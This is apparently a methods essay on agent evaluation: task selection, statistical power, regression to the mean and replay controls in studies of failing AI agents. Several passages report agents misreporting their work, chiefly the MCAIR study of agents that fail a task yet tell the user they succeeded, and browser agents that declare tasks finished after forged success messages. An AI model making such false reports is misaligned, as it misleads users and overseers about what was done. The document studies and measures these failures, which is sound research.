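If an intervention adds a fixed number of percentage points to the pass rate, its effect is easier to detect on tasks that agents rarely pass than on tasks they pass about half the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140 runs in each arm, while detecting a rise from 45% to 55% takes about 390, because results near 5% vary less by chance.

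A shift in log-odds is a reasonable model of a change that might help a little on every task, such as slightly clearer instructions, but a poor model of one that removes a single obstacle. If an agent always fails a task because it lacks a tool, supplying the tool could raise the pass rate from 0% to nearly 100%, but a study restricted to mixed tasks would exclude that task.

Some experiments require mixed tasks. For example, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* restarts agents from parts of earlier successes and failures on tasks with success rates of 20–80%, making 15 attempts per task under each condition. It reruns the tool calls from the copied steps in the live environment so that the agent continues from a consistent state.

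The results differed by field. When agents built machine-learning models to predict the properties of materials, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to beat the baseline, and steps from a failed run made little difference. When agents had to identify molecules or dissolved ions, steps from a successful run helped only if agents received all but the last one or two, which left them little to do. Receiving nearly all of a failed run cut their success rate to 12% or less. If agents had always failed or always passed these tasks without the added steps, the study could have detected only gains or only drops, respectively.

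A study may not find enough mixed tasks, though. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld. The model got full marks in every run on 42 tasks and in no run on six. Only the remaining two tasks were mixed, with full marks in four of the five runs.

Even with many mixed tasks, an intervention could raise the pass rate on those with ambiguous instructions just by making the agent's guesses match what the task's author intended.

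### Task sets for rankings and for scores

Ndzomga compared keeping only tasks with 30–70% pass rates with several other rules for choosing the same number of tasks. Each rule was scored by the correlation between agents' ranking on the subset and their ranking on the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order. The figures below average the published results over the seven benchmarks with results for all five rules.

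| Rule for choosing tasks | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Pass rates of 30–70% | 0.94 |
| Easiest tasks | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.88 |
| Spread evenly over difficulty levels | 0.88 |
| Greedy (add whichever task most improves score prediction) | 0.86 |

The hardest tasks were by far the worst choice, averaging 0.64 across the experiments. The easiest tasks did well largely because they include most of the tasks in the 30–70% range on benchmarks with many hard tasks.

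Ndzomga concludes that spreading tasks over difficulty levels is better than choosing them at random, with overall averages of 0.875 and 0.816 respectively. But the random average appears to include SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which random choice did very badly, and there is no SciCode figure for the spread-out choice. The two methods were about equal on the other seven benchmarks. A single random draw is still risky, since one gave a correlation of only 0.54 on a web-browsing benchmark.

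SciCode also had too few tasks in the 30–70% range for a stable ranking (4 of 65), so Ndzomga left it out of the main results. When fewer than 10% of tasks qualify, Ndzomga suggests widening the range to 25–75% and then to 15–85%. He advises against the method if too few tasks qualify even then, if a team will test only a few agents, or if it needs absolute scores.

A subset used to estimate absolute scores should resemble the full set. Aggarwal and colleagues choose tasks so that the pattern of models' results on the subset is as close as possible to the pattern on the whole benchmark. For each of nine model configurations, they chose a subset without using that configuration's results, then predicted its full score. With 32 OSWorld tasks, the average error was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for random samples balanced by difficulty, 5.9 for simple random samples and 8.1 for a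 method inspired by Item Response Theory.

Subsets chosen to rank agents or predict their scores are not designed to measure an intervention. Tasks that every agent fails add noise to a ranking, but an intervention could rescue them. A subset that predicts scores well may have too few failed tasks to show whether an intervention rescues any.

### Choosing the proportions

Product teams that follow Anthropic's guide keep two sets of tasks, one with a low pass rate and one with a pass rate near 100%. They can move a task from the first set to the second once the agent passes it reliably. Anthropic advises running both sets because a change that improves results on one may worsen them on the other. It also warns that as a set's pass rate nears 100%, large improvements in ability raise the score only slightly. An intervention study can divide its tasks the same way and report the effect on each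 set separately.

Anthropic also recommends "balanced" sets, meaning sets that test both when a behaviour should occur and when it should not. When its staff built tests for web search, they included questions that called for a search and questions the model should answer from what it already knew. A set can have equal numbers of passed and failed tasks and still lack this balance. If every question required a search, an intervention that made the agent search for everything would look like an improvement.

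The proportions of failed, mixed and passed tasks should depend on what the team wants to find out.

Choosing passed, failed and mixed tasks **in proportion to their shares of the pool** suits a team deciding whether to adopt an intervention. If the pool resembles the work the agent will do, the average estimates the intervention's overall effect on that work. However, a rare group may be too small to study, like the 13 failed tasks in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

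**Using only mixed tasks** suits a team that wants to know whether an intervention has any effect, or whether a particular step influences the outcome. This choice needs the fewest runs if the expected effect is a small shift in log-odds. It can't show whether the intervention gives the agent a new ability or damages a reliable one.

**Equal groups** suit a team that wants to know where an intervention helps and where it harms. The separate effects in the three groups are the useful results. The overall average has little practical meaning, since few real workloads contain the groups in equal numbers. The smallest group limits the size of the study. Shen and colleagues' pool of 150 tasks has only 28 with no passes, so a study with equal groups could use at most 84 tasks.

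For most intervention studies, the best default is to use equal numbers of passed, failed and mixed tasks. A team can calculate the average effect for any mix, including the candidate pool's, from the effect in each group, but it can't work out the group effects from a single average. Matching the pool's proportions works just as well once the pool is large enough to put a useful number of tasks in every group.

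### Pairing the tasks

An intervention study should run the agent with and without the intervention on the same tasks, then compare the results task by task. If the two arms use different tasks, one may do better because its tasks are easier.

*OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming inside a game engine, can detect smaller differences between models by comparing them task by task. With 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, this pairing gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 9.2 percentage points between a typical pair of models. Without pairing, the difference would have to be 18.3 points. Since the detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, an unpaired comparison would need about four times as many tasks to detect a 9.2-point difference.

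With one run per task in each arm, only tasks that pass in one arm and fail in the other provide information about the effect. Let *D* be the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the arms, and let *E* be the average effect. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level is roughly

*N* = 7.85 *D* / *E*².

| Share of outcomes that differ | 3-point effect | 5-point effect | 10-point effect |
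| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 1,130 tasks | 410 tasks | 100 tasks |
| 30% | 2,620 tasks | 940 tasks | 240 tasks |

Liu and Han's results fit the first row. They estimate that a study with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five, while one with 45 tasks would detect a difference of about 12 points only about half the time. At the median, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold also altered 13%. A count of changed outcomes is therefore weak evidence of an intervention's effect without unchanged reruns for comparison.

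Formulas of this type are accurate enough for planning. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses one to calculate how many items a paired pass/fail comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. In simulations with that many items, the actual chance was between 79.6% and 82.7%.

A team that wants separate results for each group must apply the calculation to each. Suppose an intervention causes a 10-point loss on tasks the agent would otherwise always pass. Every changed outcome is a harm, so *D* and *E* are both 10%, and about 80 tasks are enough. On mixed tasks with pass rates near 50%, chance alone makes about half of the outcomes differ, so detecting a 10-point effect takes nearly 400 tasks with one run each. Repeated runs are therefore most useful on mixed tasks.

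### More tasks or more runs

Repeated runs reduce the luck in each task's result, but they don't remove the variation between tasks. With *N* tasks and *R* runs per task in each arm, the variance of the estimated effect is about

(*τ*² + 2*v*/*R*) / *N*,

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effect from task to task and *v* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. The table assumes that all the tasks have pass rates near 50% and that *τ* is 15 points.

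| Tasks | Runs per task in each arm | Smallest effect detectable 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 20 points |
| 100 | 10 | 7.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | 4.2 points |

The second, third and fourth rows all use the same number of runs, and the study with the most tasks can detect the smallest effect. But each new task has to be checked and sorted, which can cost more than repeating an old one. Ten runs on each of 100 well-checked tasks may be a better use of money than one run on each of 1,000 unchecked tasks.

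*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compares scaffolds before and after language models revise them, in 27 independent series of revisions. With one evaluation of each version, the smallest average change it can detect is about 6.4 to 6.7 points on its scoring scale. It estimates that unlimited repeats would lower this only to about 5.9, because the series differ so much.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of a whole benchmark are needed to compare two agents. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 9 runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 15 give a 95% chance. These figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply when asking whether one agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks. A claim about similar tasks elsewhere must also allow for variation between tasks.

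All these calculations require an effect size, and a team shouldn't take it from the largest effect in a pilot. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the widest gap they found between pairings of agent and model would take about 20 runs of each pairing, and that detecting the widest gap between two agents with the same model would take about 66. They point out that these gaps are probably overestimated because they chose them after seeing the data, and they advise planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

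By that standard, Anthropic's suggestion of starting with 20–50 tasks suits only early development, when changes have large effects. If 30% of outcomes differ between the arms, a study of 50 tasks with one run each can reliably detect effects of about 22 percentage points or more.

A pilot should also record how often the intervention acts. In Sethi's main experiment, three of the answer-checking methods replaced no answers on the 60 arithmetic problems, so comparing their scores could not show whether replacing answers helped. If an intervention acts on only a tenth of the tasks and has an effect of 20 points on those, its average effect across all tasks is 2 points, and the study needs enough tasks to detect that.

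## Why tasks chosen for past failure improve without any help

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and one run of each produces 50 failures. A researcher adds a useless sentence to the agent's instructions and reruns the failed tasks. About 25 of them pass. If the researcher compares this result only with the first run, the sentence seems to have fixed half the failures.

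This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again. Some of the 50 failures were due to bad luck that doesn't recur in the rerun. The researcher mistakenly used the same runs both to choose the tasks and to set the baseline, which statisticians call *circular analysis*.

### How many failures pass on a rerun

Let *μ* be the average true pass rate in the pool and *σ*² its variance from task to task. A task with pass rate *p* fails once and then passes with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Among tasks that failed their first run, the expected share that pass the next is therefore

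E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*] = *μ* − *σ*² / (1 − *μ*).

If every task has the same pass rate, *σ*² is zero and the failed tasks pass at the pool's average rate when rerun. If every pass rate is either 0% or 100%, the failed tasks keep failing. Most pools are somewhere in between.

For tasks that failed several times, the calculation needs the whole distribution of pass rates. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). With *a* = *b* = 1, the pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and with both below 1, most tasks are near one end or the other. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability of *n* straight failures, gives another Beta distribution, with *b* + *n* in place of *b*. The mean of a Beta distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the expected pass rate after *n* failures is

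*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

With evenly spread pass rates, this is 1/3 after one failure, 1/5 after three and 1/12 after ten.

The tasks in Shen and colleagues' pool regress less toward the mean, because their agent either passed every run or failed every run on most of them. Based on their counts of passes in eight runs, a task that failed one run passes the next about 17% of the time, and a task that failed three runs in a row passes the next about 7% of the time. A Beta distribution of pass rates with *a* = 0.23 and *b* = 0.11 gives almost the same figures.

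Chance played a larger part on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) ran three GPT-5.6 models twice on each of 87 tasks, and each model passed 16–19 tasks in exactly one of the two attempts. These figures and the share of tasks passed twice imply that when the weakest model failed an attempt, it passed the other attempt at the same task 23–28% of the time, compared with 35–44% for the strongest model. Stronger agents fail less often, and a larger share of their failures is due to chance.

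### Stricter selection leaves more broken tasks

Requiring more failures removes lucky and unlucky cases, but it doesn't remove broken tasks, which fail every time. If pass rates are evenly spread, a share 1/(*n* + 1) of the sound tasks fails all *n* runs. If 10% of the pool is broken, the formula for the broken share among failures gives the following figures.

| Failures required | Sound tasks that pass the next run | Broken share of the chosen tasks | All chosen tasks that pass the next run |
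| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 of 3 | 20% | 31% | 14% |
| 5 of 5 | 14% | 40% | 9% |
| 10 of 10 | 8% | 55% | 4% |

In a pool of 1,000 tasks, requiring ten failures leaves about 182, of which 100 are broken. The agent would pass only 4% of the 182 on a rerun. Much of that stability comes from tasks that nobody can pass, so it could falsely reassure a researcher.

Checking the tasks is therefore more important when there are more runs. If reviewers had caught 80 of the 100 broken tasks beforehand, about 20% of the tasks with ten failures would be broken, instead of 55%.

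### Tasks chosen for past success get worse

The same reasoning applies to passes. After *n* straight passes, the next run fails with expected probability *b*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). If pass rates are evenly spread, this is also 1/5 after three passes.

Choosing tasks by their past results can make a useless intervention appear to help on hard tasks and harm performance on easy ones. Suppose a study chooses equal numbers of tasks that passed all three runs and tasks that failed all three, then uses those same runs as the baseline. With the intervention, the failed group's pass rate rises from 0% to 20%, and the passed group's falls from 100% to 80%. The intervention caused neither change, but the overall average stays at 50%, so it doesn't reveal the error.

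When past failures and past successes are rerun, how far each group's pass rate moves depends on the pool's average. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together, on 200 web tasks. At most 64 of the 600 runs succeeded. They reran the 536 recorded failures up to three times each, which repaired 6.9% of them. They also reran 54 successes three times each, and 85 of those 162 reruns failed. The pool's average pass rate was low, so the failures were already close to it and the successes were far above it.

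Luan and colleagues also tested two common repair methods on the same failures. One showed the system its failed answer and asked it to find its mistakes before trying again, and the other used a separate model as a critic. With up to three attempts, the first method repaired 4.3% of the failures and the second repaired 3.7%. Plain reruns did better than both, though either method might look slightly useful without that comparison.

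### What no-op replays found

A no-op replay, which restores a run and changes nothing, measures how often the agent would succeed from that point without help.

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, used no-op replays to study small errors in multi-agent systems, such as a failed tool call or a click on the wrong link. They chose 50 successful and 50 failed runs for each of seven combinations of system and benchmark. Where a combination had too few of either, they ran the system again until they had enough. From the point of each error, they continued the run once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

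| System and benchmark | Failures that passed after no-op replay | Failures that passed after correction | Difference in points (95% interval) | Successes that passed again after no-op replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) | 98.0% |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) | 100.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) | 96.3% |
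| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) | 82.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) | 89.3% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) | 36.7% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) | 40.2% |

The control matters most for MathChat on GSMPlus, a set of arithmetic problems. With corrections, 49% of the failed tasks passed, but 42% passed without any, and the difference could be chance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the same system almost never recovered by itself, so nearly all of the 42% of failed tasks that passed there with corrections can count as an effect of the correction. Using the same allowance for luck on every benchmark would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

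Corrections clearly beat no-op replay in four of the seven combinations, although Huang and colleagues didn't adjust the intervals for the seven comparisons. The reason the corrections worked is less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and may be more capable than the agents it helped, so some of the gain could come from its general ability rather than from fixing the particular error. A control in which Gemini rewrote a step without correcting the error would help separate the two effects.

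The last column shows that most of the originally successful runs with Magentic-One and MrlX failed when the agents continued from the same point. The original successes may have been lucky, or the replay may have failed to restore something the agents needed. The pass rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

### A placebo for each correction

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a similar control to test how well language models can diagnose failures. The agents work in a simulated retailer's back office, where they issue refunds, recall products and correct stock records. A second model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. Canale and Soulis restore the environment to that step, apply the proposed action and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the difference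 between the two success rates.

Any free text in the proposed action is removed or shortened to keep the diagnosing model from simply telling the agent what to do. This makes the comparison fairer than one in which a strong model can pass instructions to a weak agent.

They also tried to exclude unlucky failures from the start. A failure became a candidate only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three fresh attempts. They then replayed the agent's own action five times from just before its first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, and kept the failure only if at most one replay succeeded. This removed 16 of the 78 candidates, so failing two of three attempts was weak evidence of a stable failure.

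The 62 remaining failures had passed only 3.5% of these replays. When Canale and Soulis later replayed the agent's own actions from randomly chosen steps, 27.7% passed. Regression to the mean would produce some of the increase, because they had kept only runs with few successes. The restart points also differed, and an agent that restarts before its mistake has a chance to avoid it. Either way, 3.5% would have been a poor baseline. They avoid the problem by running a new placebo at each step that a diagnosing model chooses.

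Subtracting the placebo can change the order of the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's corrections led to success 53.2% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon's 52.3%. But subtracting the placebo left DeepSeek with 42.3 points and Gemini with 48.4, because DeepSeek had more often chosen steps from which the agent could recover by itself. This difference is not statistically significant, and neither is any other difference among the 13 models after correction for multiple comparisons. But the best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points with a 95% interval of 40 to 63, so its corrections clearly did more than a restart.

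Five replays are too few to measure the placebo for a single failure. In one run, the agent's own action led to success in none of the five replays from step 34, three of the five from step 42 and one of the five from step 43. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The errors partly cancel over 62 failures, so the average is much more reliable than any single score.

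Canale and Soulis also looked for stable failures by a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of its attempts on 70 tasks. Only three of its failures met the two-out-of-three rule, and the agent passed 60%, 80% and 80% of the replays of those three. Luck alone could have produced all three. An agent with a 92% chance of passing each task would fail about 17 of the 210 first attempts, and about 15% of those failures would be followed by at least one more failure in two retries. Chance would therefore produce between two and three failures that appear systematic. A study of a strong agent may need either harder tasks or many more repeats.

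### What has to stay the same in a replay

A fair control gives the agent the same starting state, remaining budget and number of attempts as the intervention does, but each of these is easy to get wrong.

The starting state includes things that neither the agent nor the researcher can see. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and compared the printed output, database changes and grader's result with the originals. All three matched in 42 runs with the recorded settings, and in 68 runs when they also reset the random-number generator before every step.

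Most of the extra mismatches were harmless differences in text, such as the expiry time of a login token. Without the text comparison, the counts were 66 and 70. A strict comparison can therefore throw out many usable replays.

But a replay can pass all three checks and still differ in a way that matters. Liu and Lu ran the same short program after two reconstructions that had both passed. The program logged out of a music app and then tried to add a playlist with an older login token. In one reconstruction this worked. In the other, the old and new tokens were identical, so logging out had cancelled both, and the app rejected the request. A study that started the control from one of these states and the intervention from the other could mistake this difference for an effect of the intervention. Both runs should continue from the same saved state or, if that is impossible, from states reconstructed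 by the same method.

Replaying a run's recorded actions without the model tests the environment separately from the agent's randomness. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) do this in *Lost in Recovery*, which tests how well agents undo mistakes on a computer. They repeat the exact actions of a successful run several times and keep the run only if every repetition succeeds. A screenshot wouldn't be enough for this check, because a hidden configuration file can change while the screen looks the same.

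As another check, Shen and colleagues used their replay system to restart the agent from the very beginning of five failed runs. The success rates did not differ significantly from those of ordinary runs. This check takes little effort and tests whether the replay system itself changes the results, although with only five runs it would miss a small change.

They also gave restarted agents only the steps left in the original budget. This limit mattered, because 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. If the intervention gets a full new budget while the control gets only what was left of the old one, some of the measured effect will be due to the extra steps.

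Extra attempts also improve results without any help. An agent with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five. When Bang and colleagues restarted failed runs from different points, restarting from an intermediate step worked better than restarting from the beginning, but the advantage shrank as both got more attempts. A repair method that gets three tries should be compared with a control that also gets three.

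### Fresh baselines and randomised controls

The simplest remedy for regression to the mean is to measure the baseline with new runs. In the opening example, that baseline would be about 50%, so the useless sentence would show no effect.

The runs used to select tasks must be separate from the runs used to set the baseline at every stage. If a team discards tasks because the agent passed them in the new baseline runs, it has made another selection and needs a third set of runs. A team that uses estimates to choose where to intervene also needs new runs to measure the result. Shen and colleagues looked for points in failed runs where starting again seemed better than continuing. Based on the runs they had used to choose these points, they predicted that 45% of restarts would succeed. In 240 new runs, 39% did. The difference could be due to chance, but selection would also make the new rate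 lower than predicted.

A separate baseline can still be misleading if the agent or its environment has changed since the baseline was run. Running the baseline at the same time as the intervention, in random order, solves this and also allows the study to include other controls.

Agarwal and Jain did this in a test of short instructions that appear when an agent is about to repeat a known type of mistake. For example, agents often started a server that shut down when their session ended. If an agent was about to finish with such a server, the instruction was to restart it so that it would keep running after the session ended, and then check it. The test covered 14 tasks to which the instructions applied, with two attempts per task under each of five conditions.

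| Condition | Attempts passed |
| --- | --- |
| Targeted instructions | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| No intervention | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| General review request at the same moments | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| General instruction to verify the work | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| General request to reconsider | 12 of 28 (43%) |

Agarwal and Jain had written the instructions after reading failed attempts. If they had used those attempts as the baseline, the baseline would have been 0% and the apparent gain would have been 61 points. The new baseline reduces the gain to about 21 points. The third condition tests whether the interruption alone helps, and it apparently doesn't. The targeted instructions did 25 points better than the interruption alone, with a 95% interval of 7 to 46, but the planned significance test gave *p* = 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

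Randomisation doesn't show that the instructions would help on other tasks. Agarwal and Jain developed them from failures on the same benchmark, after trying 13 configurations with this model. The instructions contain no task names or answers, but they may still work better on these 14 tasks than on others. Finding out would require testing them on tasks that played no part in their development.

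Even with proper controls, a small study can produce a promising result by luck. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) describes a test on four programming tasks where agents had repeatedly stopped because of badly formatted tool calls. Each task got five new baseline attempts and five with the intervention, which cleared the conversation but kept the agent's code. The plan allowed a larger study if success rose by at least five points or two runs recovered, provided that the cost rose by no more than 20%. With 20 attempts in each arm, five points is a single extra success. If the true pass rate were 10% in both arms, the intervention would still beat the baseline by at least one success about 39% of the time. This threshold is reasonable for deciding what to study next, but the larger study should exclude the pilot's runs from its result.

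### Estimating a baseline without new runs

Sometimes new baseline runs are impossible, for example because the provider has withdrawn the model. A team can then correct the old estimates by *shrinkage*, which moves each task's pass rate towards the average for the pool. If pass rates follow a Beta distribution, a task with *c* passes in *n* runs gets the estimate

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

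The distribution that fits Shen and colleagues' pool gives a task with no passes in three runs an estimated pass rate of 7% instead of 0%. The team can then compare the results of the intervention with that 7%.

To estimate *a* and *b*, the team needs results from the whole pool, including the tasks it didn't select. If it assumes the wrong distribution of pass rates, the correction will be wrong too. For that pool, assuming evenly spread pass rates would give a baseline of 20%, and an intervention with no effect would appear to lower the pass rate by 13 points. Shrinkage is a reasonable way to reanalyse an old study, but it is a poor substitute for a new baseline because it corrects a group's average much better than any single task's pass rate and doesn't correct for changes in the model or the environment.

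### Tasks that one agent failed

If researchers keep only the tasks that agent A failed, comparing A with agent B on those tasks will be unfair to A, even if both agents get new baseline runs.

Suppose both agents have pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they are equally good overall, and the study keeps tasks that A failed three times. In new runs, A passes 20% of them. B's result depends on how similar the agents are:

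- If B has the same pass rate as A on every task, it also passes 20%.
- If B's pass rates are unrelated to A's, it passes 50%.
- If they match on half the tasks and are unrelated on the other half, B passes 35%.

In the last two cases B looks much better than A, and more runs would only make the false difference look more certain. The tasks were selected for A's weaknesses, which are real, but not for B's.

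Any set built by removing what a particular model can do has this problem. For instance, *SearchArt* removes questions that its baseline model can answer without searching, so the set would be unfair to that model in a comparison of what models know. The 62 failures in *ReplayRCA* come from three weaker agents, with 41 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and none from Qwen 3.8 Flash. This doesn't matter for comparing models that diagnose the failures, but a comparison of the agents on those tasks would favour Qwen.

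Choosing tasks that an agent has failed can also favour an improved version of that agent. Agarwal and Jain report that Terra, the middle of their three models, reached 71.4% with the targeted instructions on its 14 tasks, while the more expensive Sol reached 64.3% without them. But these were the tasks for which Terra had instructions, and no tasks were chosen to suit Sol. The lead is also fragile, because Terra passed only 61% of its attempts on the same tasks with the same instructions in the randomised test. The result supports using the instructions on tasks like these, but it does not show that they make Terra as good as Sol in general.

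To compare two agents, a team can take equal numbers of tasks from each one's failures. In the example with unrelated pass rates, both would then average 35%. A third agent added later would average 50% and look better than either, so the set is fair only for comparing the first two. A team can also choose tasks using the results of an agent that isn't in the comparison, although this may still put a closely related model at a disadvantage. A random sample from the whole pool avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on which agent ran first, but it needs to be larger because it will contain more easy tasks.

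## Comparing failures with successes in studies of diagnosis and detection

Counting what agents do in failed runs can't show why the runs failed. If an agent repeats steps in 60% of its failures and also in 60% of its successes, the repetition doesn't explain the failures. Studies that explain failures or test a failure detector therefore need successful runs for comparison, and the source of those runs affects the result.

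MAST, a taxonomy from UC Berkeley, lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, based on 150 recorded runs. Its developers report that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) quote this remark in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* while criticising explanations that rest on labelled transcripts alone.

A comparison with successes shows how much a label is worth. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail, *a* the share of failed runs with a certain behaviour, and *c* the share of successful runs with it. A run with the behaviour then fails with probability

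*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*c*).

If *a* and *c* are equal, the formula gives *f*, so the behaviour carries no information. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST's labels to failed and successful runs of agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. The label "incorrect verification", meaning that the agent approved a wrong result, separated the two groups best. The last column applies the formula with half of the runs failing.

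| Model | Label in failed runs | Label in successful runs | Chance that a labelled run failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% | 83% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 65% |

Step repetition was common in both groups for Gemini 3 Flash, at 71% and 59%, so seeing it would change a 50% estimate of the chance of failure by only about five points. It was still the most frequent label overall, at 15.7% of the total compared with 9.1% for incorrect verification, so a team that only counted labels would probably have tried to fix repetition first.

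Even the better label, "incorrect verification", is weak evidence of a cause. It partly restates the outcome, because an agent can't approve a wrong result in a run that has none.

### Runs of the same task

Pooling runs from easy and hard tasks can create a difference between passed and failed runs that doesn't exist within either group of tasks. In this invented example, the agent repeats steps more often on hard tasks, but at each difficulty level it repeats them equally often whether it passes or fails.

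| Tasks | Failed runs with repetition | Successful runs with repetition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Hard | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Comparing passed and failed runs of the same mixed task avoids this problem, because the instructions, environment and grader are the same. For each task, a team can subtract the share of passed runs that show the behaviour from the share of failed runs that show it, then average the differences over tasks. In Jha and colleagues' study, 38% of the scenarios were mixed for Gemini 3 Flash.

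This comparison can't show whether a behaviour causes failure or results from it. An agent may fail because it repeats steps, or repeat steps because it is already stuck. Counting only behaviour early in a run helps, though even that can be a symptom of an earlier mistake. Tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails also can't show what makes it fail every time, such as a missing ability.

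### Different tasks of the same type

When an agent always fails a task, researchers need to compare those failures with successes on other tasks. Matching the tasks by type and length removes the most obvious differences, but they can still differ in difficulty, wording and grader quality.

Failures and successes are best matched on a length that researchers can fix before the agent starts, such as the time a person needs for the task, because the length of the run itself is partly a result of failing. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on τ-bench's airline tasks and slightly shorter on its retail tasks. If getting stuck makes a run longer, choosing successes that took equally long removes part of the difference the study is meant to explain.

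In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) needed comparison cases for a detector of false reports, in which an agent fails at a task but tells the user it succeeded. They took the failure scenarios from an existing set of tasks with missing files, decoy sources and blocked downloads. For the success scenarios, they had GPT-5.5 write new tasks in the same categories, with working tools. They dropped runs of the success scenarios that didn't complete the task, and resampled the failure scenarios to bring the numbers of false and honest reports closer together. The final set has 3,210 runs, 940 of which contain false reports.

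This design holds the agent, the task category and the style of prompt constant, but the task, its author and the state of the tools vary. Every false report comes from a scenario with an obstacle, so a detector could score well by recognising that a tool had failed, or even that GPT-5.5 had written the task. Testing it on new task categories wouldn't rule this out, because the obstacles would again occur only in the cases with false reports. A better test would use only the failure scenarios and compare agents that reported the failure honestly with agents that didn't, since both groups would have faced the same obstacles.

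### Pairs made by altering a task

A third approach is to take a task the agent can pass and change one thing. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Each agent attempted every task once on the normal website and once on a changed one, with the same instruction and success criterion. In one case, the agent returned an item to a shop, and the site confirmed the return although the server had recorded nothing. Every change had to be reproducible, visible to the agent, realistic, and possible for a competent user to work around.

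The changes lowered the pass rates of six agents that read the page as text by an average of 22.9 percentage points. On average, each agent failed 49.4% of the tasks it had passed on the normal sites, though some of this is regression to the mean, because each condition was run only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of the tasks on the normal sites and 44.5% on the changed ones, a net loss of 27.6 percentage points. It failed 41.7% of the tasks it had passed on the normal sites, which is about 30% of all tasks, so it must have passed between 2% and 3% of all tasks only on the changed sites, presumably by chance. The average drop is reliable enough, but anyone studying individual pairs should repeat both conditions.

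Yin and colleagues also had people attempt 140 of the tasks, twice in each condition, and rate them afterwards. On the second attempt, people passed 80.7% of the normal tasks and 75.0% of the changed ones. Most of the changed tasks therefore remained solvable, and the changes affected people much less than agents. The results don't show whether the quarter of changed tasks that people still failed were solvable. A study of individual failures could keep only the pairs in which a person passed both versions.

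Altered pairs show that the change made the agent fail, but the mix of failures depends partly on which changes the researchers chose. Yin and colleagues classify 75% of the six agents' failures as "belief failures", in which the agent declares the task finished although something is missing. About a sixth of the runs on changed sites contained a forged success message, which was designed to produce this error. Four of the six agents ended 99–100% of these runs by declaring the task finished, whether they had passed or failed, so the declaration can't explain why they failed some runs and passed others. Whether they checked the site's state before finishing might explain it. A study could test this by comparing how often agents check in passed and failed runs, or by making them check.

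| Source of the comparison cases | What it holds constant | What may still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed and failed runs of one mixed task | Task, environment, grader, agent | Causes and symptoms look alike; always-failed tasks are missing |
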